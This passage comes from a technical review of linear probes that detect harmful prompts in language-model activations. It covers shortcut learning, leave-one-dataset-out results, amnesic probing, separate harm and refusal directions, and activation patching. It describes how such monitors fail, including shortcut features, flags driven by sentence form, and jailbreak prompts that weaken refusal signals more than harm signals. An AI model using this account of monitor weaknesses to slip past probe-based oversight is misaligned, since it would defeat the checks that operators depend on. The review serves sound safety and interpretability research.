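| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 21.0% | 98.0% |
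| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 36.5% | 100.0% |

Paraphrasing left the harmless meaning unchanged, so most of these flags must have come from the form of the sentence. I find this the most convincing result in the paper, but it would be stronger with a paraphrase of the original harmful prompts. If the probes still flagged those, they must also have been responding to content; otherwise, form would explain nearly everything.

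Vocabulary also affected what the probes flagged. XSTest includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", and the probes flagged 40 to 80% of them.

### How much of the fault lies in the training data?

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes inherently learn superficial patterns, because logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the rewrites, and probes on the first and middle layers also did badly on new datasets. But all of these probes were trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 texts from each, and two such datasets will differ in many ways besides harm.

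Sentence form is one likely difference, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that relied partly on sentence form would miss much of AdvBench, as this one did. The probe cannot have relied on sentence form alone, because it correctly passed about nine-tenths of Dolly, which also contains many questions.

The lowest figures may also exaggerate the failure. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful texts, so accuracy on them is the share of texts that the probe scores above a cutoff set on other data. A probe that scored all of AdvBench just below the cutoff and all harmless texts far below it would have 0% accuracy on AdvBench, although a lower cutoff would separate the two perfectly. AUROC would show that separation, but the paper reports only accuracy.

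These probes used every coordinate at a single token, while detectors like SIREN, the main subject of this report, select neurons and average over all tokens. Averaging might reduce the influence of how a prompt ends. Sparsity doesn't obviously protect against shortcuts, since an L1 penalty readily keeps a neuron that detects one if it separates the training texts well.

Other studies have found that harm probes can work on new sources. Jiao and colleagues take SIREN's success on an unseen benchmark as evidence that it did not just memorize surface patterns. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed probes with a fixed word-count classifier on an outside source. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886, while the word-count classifier reached 0.607. So the two kinds of classifier may perform equally well on familiar data even if they have learned different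 things. Success can also depend on the model. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), a set of probes for separate kinds of harm recognized HarmBench prompts well using Llama's middle layers, but much less well using Qwen2-7B.

A more demanding test pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) used language models to write 450 such pairs and checked each by hand. The probes, one for each of five models, were trained to separate AdvBench from Alpaca. They separated AdvBench from the harmless XSTest prompts with an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999, but reached only 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. At their original cutoffs, they flagged 69 to 99% of the harmless requests in those pairs.

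The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest, compared with the 40 to 80% that Wang and colleagues found. Alarming words therefore do not mislead every probe, and a good result on XSTest does not mean that a probe can tell harm from its topic. Schwarz's probes did detect some of the difference, scoring the harmful request above its partner in 83 to 93% of the pairs. Word-count classifiers trained on the same data did worse, with an AUROC of 0.535 to 0.567 on the pairs.

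When Schwarz trained probes on the pairs, AUROC on held-out pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 for the three models tested. The activations therefore contained information that the probes had not learned to use in their original training. But a word-count classifier trained on the pairs also reached 0.955, so the pairs still differ in wording, and the improved probes may rely partly on those differences.

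Kale and Vishwanath got a similar improvement for hidden instructions by changing the training data. They added the same conversations without the attack, harmless notices in the attack's format, and attacks without that format. In applications that the probes had seen in training, the median false alarm rate fell from 80% to 17% on the attack-free conversations and from 98% to 11% on the harmless notices. Part of the drop came from switching to a different classifier, but the new classifier trained without the added data still flagged 59% and 95%. Together, these results suggest that most of the problem comes from the training data, though correcting it takes unusually careful data.

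### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Adding more datasets is an obvious remedy, and *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested how far it helps. The study combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total, including harmful requests, attempts to get around a model's safety training, hidden instructions and harmless texts. Fomin trained a linear probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

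Probes on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test texts come from the same datasets, but 0.912 when tested on datasets left out of training. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Part of the drop may arise because the lower figure pools scores from many separately trained probes, whose scales can differ. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets, by as much as 25 points.

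This failure is much milder than the one Wang and colleagues reported. Both studies used AdvBench to test a dense probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin's probe caught 90.8% of the prompts, compared with 15.2% and 41.7% in the earlier study. Training on HarmBench probably helped, since accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench combined fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when Fomin left both out of the training data. HarmBench remained difficult, with only 42.8% of its prompts caught.

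Reading a different token did not solve the problem. Moving the probe from the last token of the user's message to the last token of the full prompt raised the share of HarmBench it caught from 43% to 65%, but lowered the share it caught of a dataset of email attacks from 71% to 29%.

Six of the datasets were entirely harmful and five entirely harmless, so a probe could do well in cross-validation just by recognizing which dataset a text came from. This is easy to do from the raw activations, since a separate classifier identified the dataset with 89.1% accuracy, where guessing would give about 6%. But single-label datasets can't fully explain the accuracy gap, because it was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both harmful and harmless text.

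Fomin then looked for shortcuts among individual features. Because single neurons are often polysemantic, this part of the study used features from sparse autoencoders. For each feature $j$, let $w_j$ be its weight when the probe trains on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. The feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0, which falls to 0.1 when one particular dataset is left out of training but stays near 2.0 when any other is left out. Its retention is 0.1/2.0, or 0.05. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this measure, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% were in Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cutoff, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

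Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about as often on harmless texts as on malicious ones. The other six were clearly more active on malicious texts and would have looked like good evidence to anyone who checked only how often they were active. But one of those six kept just 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing.

Low retention suggests that a feature is a shortcut but does not prove it. Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to trick a model into revealing a password, accounted for six of the features. The only other dataset of such attempts has 114 texts, so even a feature that correctly detected them would lose most of its weight without Mosscap. A feature can also lose weight because the probe shifts it to a similar feature when the data change, as happens with near-duplicate neurons.

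Removing all 14 features changed the average AUROC on left-out datasets by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Other features apparently carry much the same information. Seven attempts to close the gap, such as reweighting the datasets or removing the directions that identify them, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

In a later study, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) had more success by adding a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the message, then probing the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised AUROC on held-out datasets by up to about 4 points. Asking the model to choose between meaningless classes A and B helped about as much as asking whether the message was malicious. David and Fomin explicitly do not claim that the improved probe detects true harmfulness.

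### A faithful explanation of a bad reason

In the opening example, the probe flags "How to bake bread" because neuron 1 contributes 3 points. An explanation that describes neuron 1 as a detector of requests for instructions is faithful, and it is useful because it exposes a bad reason for the flag. Asking for instructions doesn't break any rule, so a reviewer with this explanation has good reason to overturn the flag.

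Whether the reviewer can spot the mistake depends on neuron 1 having the right name. A developer who looked only at the harmful training texts might name it "dangerous instructions", which would hide the mistake.

To make explanations more reliable, Fomin proposes multiplying each feature's contribution by its retention, which moves shortcuts down the list. This changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of 1,000 sampled prompts. The features that moved up had an average retention of 0.990, compared with 0.265 for those that moved down, but the formula makes such a gap almost inevitable. Fomin leaves testing whether people judge the new lists to be better for future work.

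The adjusted list can also be a less faithful explanation of the flag. Suppose neuron 1 has a retention of 0.1 and neuron 2 a retention of 1. For "How to make a bomb", the adjusted contributions are 0.3 and 1, so danger comes first. Danger is a sensible reason to flag the message, but the probe would not have flagged it without neuron 1, because the score would have been −1. The adjusted list is useful to a developer looking for evidence that is likely to hold up on new data. A reviewer deciding whether to trust this flag needs the original contributions, including the shortcut.

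Even with the original contributions, a reviewer may not notice the problem when the flag is correct. A reviewer who sees "How to make a bomb" will uphold the flag whatever the explanation, and may never wonder why the request for instructions counted for more than the bomb. The threat to burn down the neighbor's house shows the fault more clearly, but the probe does not flag it, so reviewers have no explanation to read.

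## Does the language model itself use what the probe reads?

Even a probe that detects harm, and not just the wording that accompanies it, may read information the language model never uses. If so, the probe's weights cannot explain why the model would refuse a message or call it harmful.

Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream, A and B, both rise with the amount of harm in a text. The later layers use A to determine whether the model refuses, and don't use B at all. If B is slightly less noisy, an L1 probe may put all its weight on B. Setting B to zero would then change the probe's flags but none of the model's responses.

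### Information that a model has but does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes find only information that a model needs. They trained small networks, with designs that predate the transformer, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to recover tense from the networks' sentence vectors. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. These are the probes' accuracies for one of the four network designs; guessing would give 50%.

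| Property | Probe accuracy, property constant in training | Probe accuracy, property varied in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Number of the subject | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Number of the object | 75.5% | 76.1% |

Across all four designs, the two accuracies never differed by more than 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When this network started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Every large language model has also had long general training, so a harm probe may likewise find information that the model learned from predicting text but does not need when deciding whether to refuse.

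Nobody knows whether the ordinary version of the task requires tense either, so Ravichander and colleagues added an artificial task whose requirements they knew exactly. The network had to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and they inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect which strings contained a "c" well above chance. It did worse on networks with fewer units, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep information the task doesn't require. Current language models have thousands of coordinates per layer, so they may keep such information too.

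### Removing what the probe reads

Amnesic probing directly tests whether a model uses a property, by removing that property from the activations and checking whether the model's behavior changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context.

The first step is to train an ordinary probe, since a property that no probe can find gives the method nothing to remove. The second is to take the probe's weight vector $w$ and subtract from each activation vector $h$ the part that lies along it:

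$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

If the activations are (3, 1) and the weights are (1, 1), then $h^\top w$ is 4, $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is 2, and the result is (3, 1) − (4/2) × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The weighted sum is now zero, as it would be for any other text, so this probe gives every text the same score.

A new probe can often still find the property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations through the rest of the model and compared its predictions with the original ones.

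Any damage to the activations could make the predictions worse, so the method needs a control that removes the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly in this experiment, a high figure because the input included the word it had to predict.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words predicted after removal | Words predicted after random removal |
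|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Beginnings of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the beginnings of phrases more easily than grammatical relations, yet removing the information about phrase beginnings did no harm. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy does not indicate how much the model relies on a property. Their conclusion holds for the part of the model they tested, but it is too strong to call phrase boundaries in general "unused". When BERT could not see the word, removing the information about phrase ends lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions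 lowered it only to 57.3%.

### Why the method of removal matters

The first row of the table also gives reason for suspicion, because BERT's vectors have only 768 coordinates. Removing 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with two gentler methods. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation of all the other classes to the average activation of that class. This takes 41 directions for grammatical relations, where INLP used 779 projections. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also works from the labels in a single pass, and is proven to leave no linear information about the property. Each cell in the table gives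 the share of words predicted after the targeted removal, then after a matching random one.

| Property removed | INLP / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

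With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so those results don't show that the model uses the property. With the other two methods, targeted removal always did more damage. The effects are also much smaller than they first appeared. Removing grammatical relations lowered BERT's score by 87 points in the original study but by only about 15 with mean projection, so most of the original drop probably came from removing other information along with them.

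The earlier example of one neuron cancelling another shows why INLP destroys so much. Neuron 1 has activation $s + d$ (harm plus sports vocabulary), neuron 2 has activation $d$, and the best probe has weights of 1 and −1. Removing that probe's direction leaves both neurons at $s/2 + d$. The harm signal is still there, so INLP trains a second probe and removes its direction too, which leaves both neurons at zero. If the model then behaves differently, it is unclear whether losing the harm information or the sports information caused the change.

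Mean projection removes the direction in which the classes' average activations differ. If sports vocabulary is equally common in harmful and harmless texts, the averages differ only in neuron 1. Removing that direction leaves activations of 0 and $d$, so all the harm is gone and the sports vocabulary remains in neuron 2. LEACE also uses the correlation between the neurons to make the smallest change that works, and would leave both neurons at $d$. Both methods give the two classes the same average activations, so every linear probe gives them the same average score and no second round is needed.

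### What a removal test can establish

To apply the method to a harm probe, a team could remove harm from the activations for the message about burning down a neighbor's house, then check whether the model still calls the message a threat. If its answers changed much more than after removing random directions, the model must use something in the removed directions. That may not be harm itself, because the removal takes out whatever differs between the harmful and harmless examples, including a violent topic if the harmless examples lack one.

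Elazar and colleagues propose a second control for this problem. They give the model the correct labels for the removed property, retrain the final stage, and check whether performance recovers. In the repeat study, accuracy with the labels restored reached 96.8% for grammatical relations after mean projection but only 87.1% after INLP, which is further evidence that INLP had removed other information. A full recovery is less informative than a partial one, because retraining itself improves performance and the labels can also supply information about anything that correlates with them.

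If nothing changes, the model may still use the property. It may hold copies of the information elsewhere or keep it in a nonlinear form that these methods don't remove, or it may have already used the information in an earlier layer.

For explaining flags, how much the team removes matters as much as how the team removes it. In the opening example, the model uses coordinate A and the probe reads coordinate B. Mean projection would remove the harm signal from both coordinates and change the model's refusals, which would make it seem that the model uses what the probe reads. Removing only the probe's direction would leave the refusals unchanged, correctly showing that the probe's weights don't give the model's reasons.

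Another test copies the part of one text's activations that lies along the probe's direction into another text's activations. If copying this part from a threat to a harmless message makes the model call the message a threat, the direction carries information that the model uses. Barez and colleagues describe this as testing whether the information is sufficient for the behavior, whereas removing the information tests whether the behavior depends on it.

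### How to measure the model's own harm judgment

These tests need a measure of the model's own harm judgment, and refusal is an imperfect one. A model may refuse a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one, or comply with a request that it would label harmful if prompted to classify it.

Asking the model whether a request is harmful measures its recognition of harm more directly. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) put the question "Is this harmful? (yes/no)" before harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless counterparts. Llama-3.1-8B answered "yes" for 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. The 2% figure shows that the model wasn't simply calling everything harmful. When it received the harmful requests without the question, it refused only 85% of them, so refusals understate what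 it recognizes.

Asking the model is also an imperfect measure, because its answer may depend on how the question is phrased and some models refuse to answer. A third measure is to ask the model to explain why a request is harmful and have a judge grade the explanation. This tests more than a single word, but the grade also depends on how well the model writes.

### Separate directions for harm and refusal

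In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model for its judgment of harmfulness and its refusal. They recorded activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. At each position they found two clusters of activations, one from harmful instructions that the model refused and one from harmless instructions that it accepted.

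Harm and refusal coincide in both clusters, so the exceptions help show which of the two the activations reflect. At the end of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model accepted lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless ones that it refused lay closer to the harmless cluster. At the end of the prompt, each exception lay closer to the cluster that matched the model's behavior. The activations thus seem to reflect harm at the end of the instruction and the coming response at the end of the prompt.

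Zhao and colleagues then took the difference between cluster averages at each position, which gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2 the two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one to the activations for a harmless request made the model refuse. To distinguish their effects, the researchers needed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would produce different answers. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

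| Request | Answer without changes | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The evidence about the harmfulness direction is strong. The direction cannot simply be making the model refuse, because the answer "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal. But a direction for dangerous topics would probably produce the same answers, so the evidence does not show that this one represents harm alone.

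The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues infer from the unchanged "No" for the cake that the model's judgment did not change. But the same direction also turned the correct "Certainly" for the bomb into "No". The direction may simply push the model toward the word "No", in which case the answer for the cake would have been "No" whatever the model judged. A reader of the online post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* asked what "refusal" means in this test, and the respondent accepted that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words of refusal. Repeating the test with neutral answers, such as "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless, would help settle this.

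Zhao and colleagues also describe the cluster that an instruction falls into as the model's internal belief about harm. This is a reading from a simple probe and needs the same evidence as any other. It is still useful, because some prompts written to get around a model's safety training weaken the refusal signal more than the harmfulness signal. A detector based on the harmfulness signal classified 75% of one set of such prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3.

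A probe may therefore pick up either harm or refusal, depending on the position at which it reads the activations. This could partly explain why, in Fomin's study, moving the probe from the end of the message to the end of the prompt caught more of HarmBench but far fewer email attacks. A model is likely to refuse an openly harmful request, but an instruction hidden in an email may not trigger a refusal. SIREN averages over all tokens, so it can mix the harm and refusal signals if it processes the closing markers along with the message.

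The answer may also depend on layer depth. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) concludes from experiments on internal components that early layers register whether a prompt is harmful, while a sparse set of neurons at the end of the model controls whether it produces the harmful content or refuses. A probe that combines layers, as SIREN does, could use signals from both.

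The language model may also have no single harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness direction can vary between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, which follows Olmo 3 7B through its training, finds that the directions for different kinds of harm are related but do not converge on one. A probe with a single harmful-or-safe label has to compromise between these directions.

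### Recognizing harm and producing it

Orgad and colleagues studied the separation differently, by removing some of the language model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each parameter, they estimated how much less likely a set of harmful responses would become if that parameter were zero. They removed the parameters with the largest effect, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. The removed parameters made up between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the total, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The harmfulness of Llama's responses fell from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. General abilities changed little, apart from a drop in following instructions.

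They repeated the procedure for refusing and for answering whether a request is harmful. The parameter sets for the different abilities hardly overlapped, with a Jaccard index below 0.033 for every pair. The table shows how the model behaved after each removal.

| Model | Ability targeted | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests called harmful | Harmless requests called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
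| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 85% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Producing harmful content | 99% | 100% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusing | 6% | 99% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Producing harmful content | 100% | 90% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Refusing | 4% | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Answering whether a request is harmful | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can lose the ability to produce harmful content and still recognize it. The table supports this, but removing the parameters for producing harmful content also made Llama call 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. Removing the parameters for refusal also affected the answers about harm, causing false alarms in Llama and misses in Qwen. Judgment and refusal are therefore distinct but connected, and less separate than the two nearly perpendicular directions might suggest.

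After the removal in the last row, Qwen called no request harmful, but it still refused 81% of the harmful ones. It could also still explain why they were harmful, though the average grade for its explanations fell from 5.0 to 4.5 out of 5. It may have lost little more than the ability to answer "yes" when asked whether a request is harmful, so a team that relied only on the yes/no answer would wrongly conclude that the model no longer recognized harm.

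The small set of parameters supports producing harmful content, but a detector that reads a user's message depends on recognizing it. The set's small size is therefore weak evidence that a few neurons hold the model's judgment of harm. Orgad and colleagues could not remove Llama's ability to answer the question about harm without also damaging its factual recall and fluency. Recognition in Llama thus seems to depend on parameters that also serve language in general, which makes it less likely that a short list of neurons could represent it. This is only suggestive, because parameters and neurons are different units.

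### What a probe trained on human labels may match

A probe learns from people's labels, which nearly coincide with the model's answers on standard datasets. If the two agree on 98% of texts, a probe that reproduced the model's answers perfectly would be 98% accurate against the human labels, but a probe unrelated to the model's judgment could be just as accurate. Only texts on which the human labels, the model's answers and its refusals disagree can show which of the three the probe follows. Examples include harmless requests that the model refuses and requests that it recognizes as harmful but complies with anyway.

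Some probes do not track whether the model answers or refuses a request. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B missed most of the requests in AdvBench, although the model usually recognizes them as harmful and refuses them.

Refusal can't be used as a measure for many moderated texts. The message about burning down the neighbor's house is addressed to the neighbor and contains no request for the model to refuse. To tell a reviewer that the language model classifies this message as a threat, a team would have to ask the model about it, then show that removing the probe's direction changes the answer more than removing a random direction does.

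## What happens when the selected neurons are changed?

Amnesic probing removes a whole property from a model's activations, so it reveals little about the few neurons that an explanation of a flag would name. A team can learn what those neurons do by changing their activations. The result depends on the new values, and even more on whether the team measures the effect on the probe or on the language model.

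### Choosing a new activation

Zero ablation sets a neuron to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. Suppose a residual coordinate averages 5.0 over ordinary texts and is 5.4 on the message about burning down a neighbor's house. Mean ablation sets the neuron to its average, which removes only the 0.4 that distinguishes this message from ordinary texts. Zero ablation removes all 5.4, most of which is typical of ordinary texts, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to threats. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates the two methods in the same way.

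The choice between setting neurons to zero and setting them to their average activation matters less when a model's averages are already close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the same units both ways and compared the losses in accuracy on a grammar test. For Llama, Mistral and three other models, whose averages are close to zero, the losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more. For GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

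Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define activation patching as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer becomes "Paris", the copied activation was sufficient to produce that answer in this context.

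A neuron is necessary for a flag if removing its signal removes the flag. It is sufficient if copying its signal from the flagged text into a harmless one produces a flag. Patching can test either claim, depending on which text supplies the signal.

| Intervention | New activation | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Necessity of the neuron's whole activation |
| Mean ablation | The neuron's average over many texts | Necessity of whatever is unusual about this text |
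| Patching from a harmless text into a threat | A value from the harmless text | Necessity, with a naturally occurring value |
| Patching from a threat into a harmless text | A value from the threat | Sufficiency, with the rest of the harmless text in place |

A stricter test of sufficiency keeps only the selected parts of the model and replaces everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) ran this test on components that its own method had identified as important for a prediction. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the other components were replaced with zeros, but in only 3% when they were replaced with values from other inputs.

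Patching one neuron at a time can also miss neurons that work together. Suppose the model classifies a text as a threat only when neuron A (violence) and neuron B (a specific target) are both active. Copying both activations into the model's run on a text about gardening changes the answer, but copying only one does not. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) derives, for idealized cases, which interactions between two sites a one-site patch cannot detect.

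### Why random neurons are the minimum control

Like amnesic probing, ablation needs a random control. In the grammar study, mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average. Mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.82%, so only about a quarter of the loss was specific to the selection.

Other selections pass this test easily. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five selected attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) in Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on grade-school math problems fell by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

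The random neurons should come from the same layers as the selected ones. Activations can differ in size from layer to layer, and a change in an early layer passes through more later computation than a change in a late one. If the layers aren't matched, the effects of these differences could be mistaken for differences between the selected and random neurons.

Even a matched random set is a weak control. Most random neurons activate similarly on harmful and harmless texts, so patching them changes very little. A stricter control would use neurons that separate the two kinds of text about as well as the selected ones but have zero weight in the probe. If patching those had the same effect, the selected neurons would be informative but no more important than these zero-weight neurons.

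### Patching a detector of AI-written text

The most complete patching study of sparse probe neurons is about detecting AI-written text rather than harmful content. Blicharz and Grunwald, whose selected neurons were fairly stable across training runs, trained probes on a frozen BERT to distinguish human writing from the output of six text generators. For each generator they used 7,500 texts, half of them written by humans, from six kinds of source, such as news and books. BERT puts a marker token at the start of every text, and they recorded the residual stream at that token after each of the 12 layers. Each layer has 768 coordinates, giving 9,216 neurons in total.

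An L1 probe selected the neurons. In 15 training runs per generator, it kept 53 to 92 neurons each time. For each generator, 45 to 62 neurons recurred in at least 12 of the runs. A new probe that used only these stable neurons was 86.5 to 97.2% accurate, depending on the generator, compared with 90.5 to 98.8% for a dense probe that used all 9,216.

Blicharz and Grunwald then used the dense probe as the detector for the interventions. They took a human text, replaced its activations on all the neurons selected in that run with those of an AI text from the same kind of source, and checked whether the probe's classification changed. They also patched activations from human texts into AI texts and tried mean ablation. Each cell below gives the result for the selected neurons, then for random sets of the same size.

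| Generator | Human texts that became "AI" | AI texts that became "human" | Accuracy lost under mean ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.23% / 0.08% | 0.65% / 0.07% | 0.03 / 0.01 |
| GPT-2 | 3.13% / 0.32% | 2.41% / 0.33% | 0.11 / 0.00 |
| MPT-30B | 1.52% / 0.14% | 1.36% / 0.17% | 0.05 / 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.73% / 0.12% | 1.35% / 0.14% | 0.10 / 0.00 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 1.07% / 0.11% | 0.92% / 0.08% | 0.11 / 0.02 |
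| Cohere Command | 8.15% / 0.79% | 5.74% / 0.77% | 1.06 / 0.06 |

Patching activations from AI texts into the selected neurons flipped the verdict on 10 to 16 times as many human texts as patching random neurons did. But for GPT-4, the verdict flipped on only about 12 in 1,000 human texts, compared with about one in 1,000 for random neurons.

Blicharz and Grunwald argue that the ratio is the informative number, because they edited fewer than 1% of the neurons that the detector reads. They are right if the question is whether the L1 probe found better neurons than chance would, but explaining why the detector gave a verdict requires the absolute number. When every selected neuron took its value from an AI text, the verdict on a human text stayed the same in 92 to 99% of cases. Patching only the neuron with the largest L1 weight flipped the verdict on at most 0.13% of human texts, and patching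 the top five flipped it on at most 0.58%. A short list of top neurons would therefore be a poor explanation of this detector's verdicts.

The ratio is also less surprising than it looks. The detector is linear, so if $S$ is the set of patched neurons, the patch changes its score by exactly

$$\sum_{j \in S} w_j\,(a_j^{\text{donor}} - a_j^{\text{target}}).$$

The L1 probe picked neurons that help separate the two classes, and the dense probe learned from the same labels. The selected neurons should therefore have larger weights in the dense probe, and larger differences between donor and target, than random ones. Blicharz and Grunwald matched the random sets by size but did not report matching them by layer. For four of the six generators, 30 to 36% of the stable neurons are in BERT's last layer, compared with about 8% expected in a random set.

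Flip rates are an imperfect measure of the neurons' influence because they also depend on how close each text already was to the cutoff. In one worked example, patching 62 neurons raised the probability that a human news article was AI-written from 0.007 to 0.654. The score before the sigmoid rose by 5.6, from about −5.0 to 0.6. The same increase would raise a score of −7 only to −1.4, and the article would still be classified as human-written. The average change in score would measure the neurons' influence more directly than the flip rate does.

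A strictly sparse probe would, by design, have given very different results. Because it reads only the selected neurons, patching all of them would give the human text exactly the donor's score, and nearly every verdict would flip. Mean ablation would give every text the same score, so accuracy would fall to chance. The low flip rates show that a dense detector depends little on the neurons that a sparse probe selects, which should concern anyone who runs a dense detector but explains its flags with a sparse probe.

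### Why injecting looked easier than erasing

Mean ablation hardly affected accuracy except for Cohere. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the signal is "easy to inject, hard to erase", which they attribute to thousands of other neurons carrying the same information. Redundancy surely explains part of the difference, but the two tests also changed the activations by different amounts.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) provides a scale for comparing changes to a neuron's activation. For two matched texts of opposite classes, a dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it midway between its values on the two texts, and −1 sets it to its value on the opposite text. Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching from an unrelated text each correspond to some dose, but the researcher usually doesn't know which.

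Half the texts in the BERT study were human-written and half were AI-written, so a neuron's overall average lies midway between its averages for the two classes. Mean ablation therefore gives an average dose of about 0, while patching gives about −1 and moves the activations twice as far. At the larger dose, AI texts became "human" about half to nine-tenths as often as human texts became "AI", so erasing was not much harder than injecting.

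The outcome measures differ too. The patching test counts every verdict that changes in one direction, whereas a loss of accuracy is new errors minus new corrections. If mean ablation turned ten right verdicts wrong and nine wrong verdicts right, the net loss would be only one verdict.

### Changing the detector and changing the model

Blicharz and Grunwald saved BERT's activations once and edited the saved copies without running BERT again, so their experiment tests the probe and not BERT's own processing. It could not have tested how BERT classifies authorship, because this BERT was not trained for that task and produces no output for it. They specify that the neurons drive "the probe's AI predictions", but a reader could easily take their phrase "causal role" to mean a role inside BERT.

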